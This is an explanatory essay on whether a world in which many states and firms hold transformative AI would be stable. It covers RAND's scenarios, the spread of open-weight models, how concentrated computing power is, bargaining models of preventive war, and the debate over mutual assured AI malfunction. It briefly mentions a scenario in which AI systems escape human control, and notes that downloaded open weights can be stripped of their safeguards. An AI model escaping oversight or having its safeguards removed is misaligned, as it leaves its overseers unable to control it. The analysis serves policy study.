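# Would a world in which many actors hold transformative AI be stable?

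## What would it mean for many actors to hold transformative AI, and how close is it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on economies and military power would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. The term covers any kind of system with such effects. AI researchers that produced fifty years of industrial progress in five would qualify, and so would automated factories that let a mid-sized country outproduce a continent. Some strategists argue that a race to be the only owner could drive the losing side to war before the winner finishes, and that access for many states and firms would remove the motive. Critics answer that wide access would replace this danger with crises among many armed rivals, misuse by small groups, and accidents by careless developers.

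### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, so the same system could audit a company's accounts and design a computer chip. Some definitions are stricter than others. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, requires AGI to be able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd acknowledge in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that nobody may be able to tell when a company crosses the threshold. This matters for questions of war because a government that fears a rival's AGI has no agreed sign to watch for.

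Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could, for example, design weapons that no human team could. AI might be transformative without being superintelligent, because a large enough number of merely competent systems could change the balance of power by working cheaply and without rest.

A holder is a state, firm or group that can run transformative AI for its own purposes, whether it built the system or obtained a copy. A defence ministry that runs a stolen model on its own servers is a holder. A company that rents access from a foreign developer may not be one, since the developer can cut off its access. Sole possession means one state or coalition has transformative AI and its rivals do not.

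Polarity is the number of powers of comparable weight in the international system. Europe before 1914 was multipolar, with several great powers; the Cold War was bipolar; the 1990s, with the United States far ahead of everyone else, were unipolar. The number of actors that hold transformative AI can differ from the number of poles. If forty governments ran the same AI model but two of them owned most of the world's computing power, there would be forty holders and perhaps two poles.

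A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears being weaker later, even if its rival has no plan to attack. A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was preventive, since Japan's leaders faced American economic sanctions and expected their position to decline. Pavel and colleagues call Japan's choice "preemptive", a common but loose use of the word that hides the important difference between acting on a forecast of decline and responding to an expected attack.

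Strategic stability means that no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to arm. Missile submarines provided much of this stability during the Cold War. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could expect to find and sink all of the other's submarines, so each kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

### Three situations that pass under one name

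People who speak of "many actors" with transformative AI may have any of three situations in mind.

"Many actors" could mean a few great powers holding transformative AI, much as a few states held nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Each government would know who the others were and could spy on, threaten and bargain with them. The term could also mean many states and firms, including middle powers and private companies. A treaty among governments would then directly cover only some of the holders. In a third case, almost anyone could run transformative AI, including a criminal gang or religious sect with rented hardware.

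An argument that works for one of these situations can fail for another. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government that has cities to lose but do nothing against a group that no one can identify. A defense of wide access that considers only actors like the United States, China and the European Union therefore doesn't answer an objection about a gang.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues offer a useful set of scenarios. They began with the academic literature on AI and geopolitics, found it short on theory, and added statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and revised them. They assumed that AGI is possible and would be transformative, and chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.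 The set therefore covers a range of futures without indicating how probable each is. Pavel and colleagues concede that most of their interviewees were AI specialists, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical causes.

The map has two axes. The first is centralisation, or whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The second is the geopolitical outcome, judged by who gains power.

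| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s (American dominance) |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (Chinese dominance) |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup (AI systems escape human control) |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

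The axes affect each other. Cheap training makes it hard for any one actor to dominate, and a political decision, such as an embargo on advanced chips, can concentrate development among a few actors.

In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The military balance survives because AGI favours neither attack nor defence when both sides have it. Widely deployed AGI also helps ordinary institutions fend off cyberattacks cheaply. But the United States and its allies restrict their rivals' access to chips and data, and end up well ahead. The scenario depends on allied unity, on commercial returns that keep private money flowing, and on developers keeping their systems under control. It also assumes that a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues leave that question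 open, and a fast follower might do nearly as well.

The "Cold War 2" scenario assumes that AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can afford it. The United States and China reach rough parity, which Pavel and colleagues classify as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its clear edge. The two powers compete over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and each tries to tie other countries to its own AI. Autonomous drones, ships and cyber weapons create more ways for a clash to start by mistake, while mutual suspicion limits cooperation on safety.

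"The Wild Frontier" reverses the assumption about cost. Advanced chips become widely available because export controls fail and new producers catch up. The models spread because developers publish powerful ones openly, thieves steal the weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), or building AGI turns out to be cheaper and easier than anyone expected. States, corporations, criminals and political radicals then all run equally powerful systems. Cautious developers try to keep control of superintelligence, but less cautious ones train it anyway. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments lose power because they must deal with all these disruptions at once. Pavel and colleagues compare this world to present-day cyber conflict, and to American fears in the 1960s that China's first nuclear test would set off a cascade of new nuclear states. Nuclear weapons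 spread to far fewer countries than many people then expected, so the second comparison could also suggest that AGI will spread less widely than this scenario assumes.

In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI accident frightens governments into signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring. The United States and China both sign and then cheat, but they develop AGI more slowly than they would have in an open race. Because verification is patchy, each suspects the other of cheating. This future, too, depends on AGI remaining expensive, because a treaty among a few countries can do little to restrict a technology that anyone can build.

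The outcome axis tracks American power rather than stability. Of the futures with several developers, only the coalition of democracies looks stable, partly because it keeps the technology away from some of the powers. But the future that ends in war over AI is in the other column. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the United States pulls ahead, and Chinese leaders come to fear permanent inferiority and consider drastic steps such as threatening force against Taiwan. The table therefore gives some support to each side of the dispute, since the war to stop a leader occurs in a world with one leader, while the worlds with several carry a standing risk of collision, misuse and accident.

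### How far the best models had spread by late 2026

AI has not yet changed economies or armies on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the spread of the strongest existing models has to serve as a proxy for how close many actors are to holding transformative AI. Models spread mainly through open-weight releases, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

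Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many tests into a single index of ability. Its latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so open developers have roughly kept pace with a fast-moving frontier.

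The lag is longer for some abilities that bear on security. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of earlier models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it appeared, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

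The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can tune a model to public questions, knowingly or not, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above every closed model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the first time a model bound for open release had come so near the top. Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On December 1, Amazon (2026) released its own open-weight model, Ergo, and compared it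 with Kimi, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and leading closed models. Amazon drew some of the test tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training.

| Score out of 100 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
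| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 60.1 |
| Public science test (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 61.2 |

The best open models have caught up on the public coding test. On very long tasks, which come closest to what an autonomous researcher or hacker would do, Opus 5.5 succeeds about three times as often as Ergo. Yet Ergo succeeds almost three times as often as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released only in April. When the leaders are improving quickly, a model can be far behind in ability but only a short time behind. Both gaps matter for war and peace because they affect what a leader could do to its rivals and how long it would have to do it.

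These figures compare published models with models on sale, but the leading laboratories also have systems that they have not released. For instance, Google DeepMind announced an "AI co-mathematician" in May 2026, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased and has no index score for. A laboratory can use such a system before any outsider tests it, which gives it a head start on top of the measured lag. The lag also depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral do so because it suits them, and any of them could keep its next model closed, by choice or on a government's orders. If the pattern of 2026 carried over to transformative AI, one actor would probably hold it alone for months rather than decades, but there is no guarantee that it will.

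### Running a model, training one, and running millions of copies

How many actors hold transformative AI depends on what an actor must be able to do to count as a holder. By late 2026, many actors could run a strong model, far fewer could train one, and very few could run vast numbers of copies.

A company or government needs only modest resources to run a single copy. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its weights take up between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on numerical precision. That is too large for an ordinary laptop, but one server with eight recent data-centre chips can hold the smallest version. Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, and a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) raised doubts about how easily others could run it at first. Individuals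 have to wait slightly longer than companies. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. At this level, the world already resembles one in which almost anyone can run the technology, some months behind the leaders.

Training a competitive model from scratch takes specialised staff and a large number of chips, and most of the companies that manage it are American or Chinese. Even so, following takes less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about eleven times larger, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. The two models scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index. An actor can also train an existing model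 further instead of starting from scratch. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the older Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Anyone who downloads open weights can do the same, as far as they can pay for the computing, so even actors that could never have built a model can modify one, including by removing its safeguards.

Running millions of copies is a different kind of power. A ministry with one server has the equivalent of a small staff, while a holder with a million chips could set whole populations of AI workers to weapons research or cyber operations at once. Computing power is extremely concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta,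 Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It puts the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the capital cost at $6.4 billion. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, as Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Colossus 2 could therefore run about fourteen times as many copies of a given model. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be far below Colossus 2's reported capacity.

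The concentration may well increase. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a country that cannot keep buying or making new chips quickly falls behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes up some of China's shortfall. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American export controls therefore let many chips through, but they have not failed in the way that "The Wild Frontier" requires.

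These figures count against an earlier RAND analysis. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI lacks obvious inputs for governments to control, in part because computing power was widely available to companies large and small. That is still a fair description of what it takes to run one model, but no longer of the resources needed to lead in AI or to use it at the scale of a national economy.

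Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. A firm with excellent weights may therefore still depend on a chip owner, which is itself subject to a government. Whether a holder with most of the chips could turn that position into lasting dominance is a separate question, but the distribution in late 2026 already shows a difference between holders and poles that talk of "many holders" tends to obscure. Each open release can add thousands of holders within days, while a new pole needs data centres, electricity and a supply of chips, which take years to build.

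## Why might a state attack a rival that is growing stronger?

Computing power grows slowly, so a government that is falling behind in AI can often see its decline coming. Political scientists have long asked when expected decline leads to war. Much of their work starts from the idea that war is a failure of bargaining.

### War as a failed bargain

War destroys lives, money and often part of the thing in dispute. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this makes war hard to explain. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is then worth $30 to each state, because an even chance of $100 is worth $50 and fighting costs $20. Both states would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

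The same holds when one side is much stronger. If state A would win with probability p, and war would do harm worth a to A and b to its rival, measured as shares of the stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. A state that would win nine wars in ten can expect a large share, but it should be able to get that share without fighting. Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that states can divide the stake. The second assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because states can add money to a deal or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

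To explain a war, one therefore has to show both why a state expected to gain from it and what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal that would have spared them its losses. Fearon finds two convincing answers to the second question.

One reason is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's government knew far more about both sides' forces than Russia's government did. Japan could not share what it knew, because Russia would have had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. Russia refused to make concessions because it believed it was much stronger.

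The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides know everything relevant but still cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses Britain in 1939 to show that private information cannot fully explain war. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more certain of his aims and therefore more willing to fight. Better intelligence can prevent a war caused by misjudgement, but it may do nothing to prevent one caused by the lack of an enforceable promise.

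### Why a rising state's promises may be worthless

A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its rival generous terms. But much of what it offers is a promise about the future. Once it is strong, it can demand better terms, and no court or police force will hold it to the old ones. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

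In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody thought it would invade the United States. Fearon argues that the American-led war aimed to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to bargain from a much stronger position.

Powell found the same mechanism behind two other kinds of war. A state that could strike first but chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first. A state that gives up strategic ground, such as the Golan Heights, makes its rival stronger in the next dispute. In each case, bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

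### The condition for attack

A simple model gives an exact condition for when a state would attack a rising rival. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a disputed region. The rising state would win a war with probability p today and with a higher probability, p′, from tomorrow on. A gain in the next period is worth d times as much as the same gain now, where d is between 0 and 1. Getting the whole stake in every period, starting today, is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

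The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on. The declining state also pays a single cost, c, as a share of what is at stake in each period. If it attacks today, it wins with probability 1 − p, so war is worth:

(1 − p)/(1 − d) − c

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole stake, 1. From tomorrow, the rising state could secure an average share of p′ by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 1 − p′ in each later period, and the best possible peace is worth:

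1 + d × (1 − p′)/(1 − d)

Attack pays if the value of war is greater than the value of peace. Multiplying both by 1 − d turns the comparison into:

1 − p − (1 − d) × c > 1 − d × p′

Subtracting 1 from both sides and rearranging gives:

**d × p′ − p > (1 − d) × c**

The left side measures how much stronger the rival will become, with tomorrow slightly discounted. The right side is the damage from war, spread over the whole future.

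Powell gives this form of the condition in his analysis of disputes over strategic territory. It is exact only if war would cost the rising state nothing. If war would cost that state r, the right-hand side of Powell's general condition is (1 − d) × (c + d × r), because a rising state that wants to avoid the cost of war will settle for less than p′. In Fearon's version, the right-hand side is (1 − d)² × c, which makes attack more attractive. In his model, the rising state later keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so the declining state gains less by waiting.

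The model also assumes that each state acts as a single person, that both know p and p′, and that a war settles the matter for good. In the model, the rising state cannot concede more than today's stake in advance, and it cannot give away the sources of its future strength. Fearon notes that states have sometimes avoided the last restriction. In classical European diplomacy, a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their motive for preventive war.

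### Three cases

Suppose that d is 0.9 and that the two states are evenly matched today, so p is 0.5.

| Case | p′ | c | d × p′ − p | (1 − d) × c | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.355 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.55 | 0.3 | −0.005 | 0.03 | No |
| Large shift, nuclear retaliation | 0.95 | 5 | 0.355 | 0.5 | No |

In the first case, war is worth 4.7 to the declining state and the best possible peace only 1.45. Even if the rising state handed over everything today, it could not prevent war, because its rival expects only a twentieth of the stake from tomorrow on. In the second case, the best peace is worth 5.05, which is more than war, so a deal is possible. War and the best peace are worth the same when p′ is about 0.59.

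The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state made the same total rise, from 0.5 to 0.95, in nine steps of 0.05, one per period, the left side would be negative at every step, and the two states could strike a new bargain each time.

Nuclear retaliation reverses the result of the first case by greatly raising the cost of war. Taken literally, Fearon's formula still implies that attack pays at a cost of 5, but only because the rising state's demand in the formula exceeds the whole stake. If that demand is capped at the whole stake, attack does not pay in his version either.

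The nuclear result depends on how much the declining state cares about the future. If d is 0.95, the left side is 0.4025 and the right side is 0.25, so attacking is worthwhile despite the retaliation, because a patient state can spread a one-time loss over a very long future. A one-time loss is a poor description of ruined cities, and Powell also models wars that permanently destroy a fraction f of the stake. An extremely patient state then attacks only if (p′ − p) × (1 − f) is greater than f. For a shift from 0.5 to 0.95, a war that destroys more than about 31 per cent of the stake is not worth starting, and a large nuclear exchange would probably destroy far more.

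Retaliation also has to be likely to deter an attack. Suppose war brings a loss of 5 if the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons and 0.3 if it cannot. With the original d of 0.9, the declining state does better by attacking whenever it puts the chance of retaliation below about 69 per cent. A small or exposed nuclear force may therefore fail to deter a preventive attack, while a second-strike capability makes such an attack very hard to justify.

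### How often has fear of decline led to war?

Historians have found preventive motives in many wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every great-power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) is a standard reference for the view that fear of decline drives states to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it for the claim that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

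According to Fearon, Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the wish to stop a rival from growing stronger is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. The outbreak of war in 1914 illustrates this. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would stir up the Slavic peoples of their empire. There was a commitment problem, because Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but everyone would have known that it had no reason to keep the promise once its army had grown. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk a war, and that private information helped turn the risk into an actual war.

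Lists of wars also leave out the many declining states that stayed at peace, so they cannot show how often decline leads to war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance plays a part in whether any particular war breaks out. The formula above can identify a state with a reason to attack, but it cannot give the probability that the state will attack.

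### When a state cannot see whether its rival is arming

The basic model treats the rival's rise as something that just happens, like population growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms. In that case, if a state can see its rival's investment perfectly, peace holds because the threat of a preventive war deters the rival from investing. If the rival can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. The other state knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence.

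Such an attack can hit a state that is not arming. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over suspected weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. Secrecy thus makes preventive war more likely, both by encouraging some states to arm and by exposing others to attack when they have not armed.

Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) models a rivalry in which one side already has a new weapon. War is more likely if the other side will probably acquire it too and if the resulting shift in power would be large and lasting. Their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) adds a state that has imperfect information about a rival's nuclear programme and must decide whether to attack before the programme succeeds. Like Debs and Monteiro's results, these are deductions from models, but they can be compared with what governments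 have done in the history of nuclear programmes.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991.

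Attacks outside a continuing war are much rarer. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, and destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel had to destroy only one main facility in each country, and neither country was close to having a bomb. Fuhrmann wrote before June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Governments have also come close to attacking and then held back. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States did not agree.

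Such raids demand much less of the attacker than the full war in the model, but they usually delay the rival's rise instead of ending it. A state might therefore bomb a laboratory in a country it would never try to conquer. The country might hit back, however, and Fuhrmann thinks a strike on Kahuta could well have led to war between India and Pakistan.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and used statistics to look for the causes. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Contrary to earlier arguments, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

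A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), and chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but not that the original researchers chose and coded the cases well.

The finding on retaliation fits poorly with some of the individual cases. Fuhrmann writes that the expected military consequences helped to keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation helped to restrain India. This may be partly because the data include serious plans as well as attacks. A government may draw up plans because it feels threatened, then drop them after considering the likely consequences. The study also concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so it offers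 little evidence about the third case in the table, where the victim can respond with a nuclear strike.

### Why the United States did not strike the Soviet Union or China

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. It did not attack during those years, even though its rival was about to grow stronger. The risk that the Soviet army would respond by advancing into Western Europe was probably a large part of the reason. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were, so a limited raid might have achieved nothing.

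Fuhrmann notes that some influential Americans still called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, after the Soviet test. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower weighed the option. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that the cost of staying ready forever might drive the country to war or dictatorship. If so, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment.

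Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. If two very patient states must together spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms every year to deter each other, and a war would permanently destroy only 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight. This motive can arise even between rivals that remain equally strong. In the American case, it never outweighed the damage a war would do, which kept increasing as the Soviet arsenal grew.

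China came closer to being attacked before it had a bomb. President Kennedy was deeply worried about its programme, and his government considered using tactical nuclear weapons against the facilities or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. According to Fuhrmann, American officials judged the likely military consequences too serious, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Under the formula, another possible reason for not attacking is that a few Chinese bombs would have changed the balance with the United States far less than a jump from 0.5 to 0.95, so the United States could tolerate them.

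During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, even though China already had nuclear weapons. It did not attack. The episode suggests that a small arsenal may not stop a stronger rival from considering a strike, even if it helps to prevent one. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that writers who apply this reasoning to AI differ widely on how likely a preventive attack would be.

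## How likely is an attack when states race to be the only holder?

Suppose governments know that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Each government then has a strong reason to race, but also a strong reason to stop any rival that pulls ahead, because it expects to be at the winner's mercy if it loses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) therefore counts preventive war among the dangers of racing. People who justify a race by the size of the prize cannot easily dismiss this danger, because a bigger prize gives the losing side more to fear.

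A race to be the only holder of transformative AI resembles the case in the model of preventive war where the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single period. A rival would have little reason to trust any promise of restraint from the leading state. Whether the rival would attack still depends on how much it would lose by attacking, and on whether its leaders believe that AI could shift power that much.

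### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account of how rivals would respond is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect great powers to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI. If every government foresees this, none should make the bid. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

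A government that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would first use spies to find out how far the rival had got. It could then damage the project covertly, for instance with a cyberattack that spoils a training run, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their proposal therefore suits a world of a few great powers, each of which keeps its position because it could sabotage the others' projects.

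The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because a nuclear power that wants peace can hold its fire until someone attacks it, while a state that enforces MAIM must be ready to attack a rival that has attacked nobody and appears to be running a large computing project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM a "hyperactive" form of assured destruction and would rather rely on mutual restraint and on systems that can survive an attack.

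Specialists also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. They cite differing views on what cyberattacks could achieve from Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, and from two commentaries on the proposal: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025) and Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute). If cyberattacks would not stop a rival, a government that wanted to enforce MAIM would soon have to choose between giving up and using missiles.

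### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

Wildeford and Delaney stated their conclusion in the title of a 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later reviewed the argument premise by premise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), drawing on the critics and on a reply to them by Hendrycks and Khoja. For simplicity, this discussion treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The same reasoning could apply to other pairs, and Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it has less hope of catching up.

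| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through attacks | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Delaney defines a loss of nearly all power as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. China might well expect this if automated AI research could turn a small American lead into a huge one. But if AI improved very suddenly, China might not notice the danger in time, and if it improved slowly, China might stay close enough that the United States never gained a decisive lead. China would therefore have both the motive and the opportunity to attack mainly if the change took months or a few years. China might also not expect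 disaster at all, because many influential people there doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligent system might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon that China could fire back.

The second premise covers a wide range of actions. At the mild end, China could hack data centres or secretly pay American criminals to cut the centres' fibre-optic cables. More severe options include murdering leading researchers and firing conventional missiles. The most extreme option on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country. The likelihood falls steeply as the actions get more severe. States already hack each other in peacetime, but no nuclear power has bombed another's civilian laboratories.

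Critics of MAIM object that it sets no clear line that a racing state must not cross. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an AI project grows one training run and one building at a time, so the United States could keep going without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Defenders reply that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also show its limits by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time for talks before escalating.

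This reply is plausible for the early steps, but gradual escalation is risky too, because the United States might treat the first attacks as a nuisance and keep building, perhaps in hardened underground sites. China would then have to escalate or accept that its threat had failed. Delaney notes that American leaders may also doubt China's resolve, since it has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

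The third premise is about how much the United States would risk for dominance. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than rule the world, and their government could present a slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. China might make this easier by agreeing to slow its own work. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate.

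Delaney multiplies the three estimates to get a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will restrain a race. The same estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that China carries out damaging sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. That refusal need not mean war, because the United States could repair the damage and carry on without retaliating. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and they are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Still, anyone who accepts anything close to them should expect a bid for sole possession to provoke sabotage much more often than open war.

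### A sole holder may have more reason to attack than its rivals

MAIM concerns attacks by states that fear falling behind. But a state that has already won the race may also want to attack, so that it remains the only holder.

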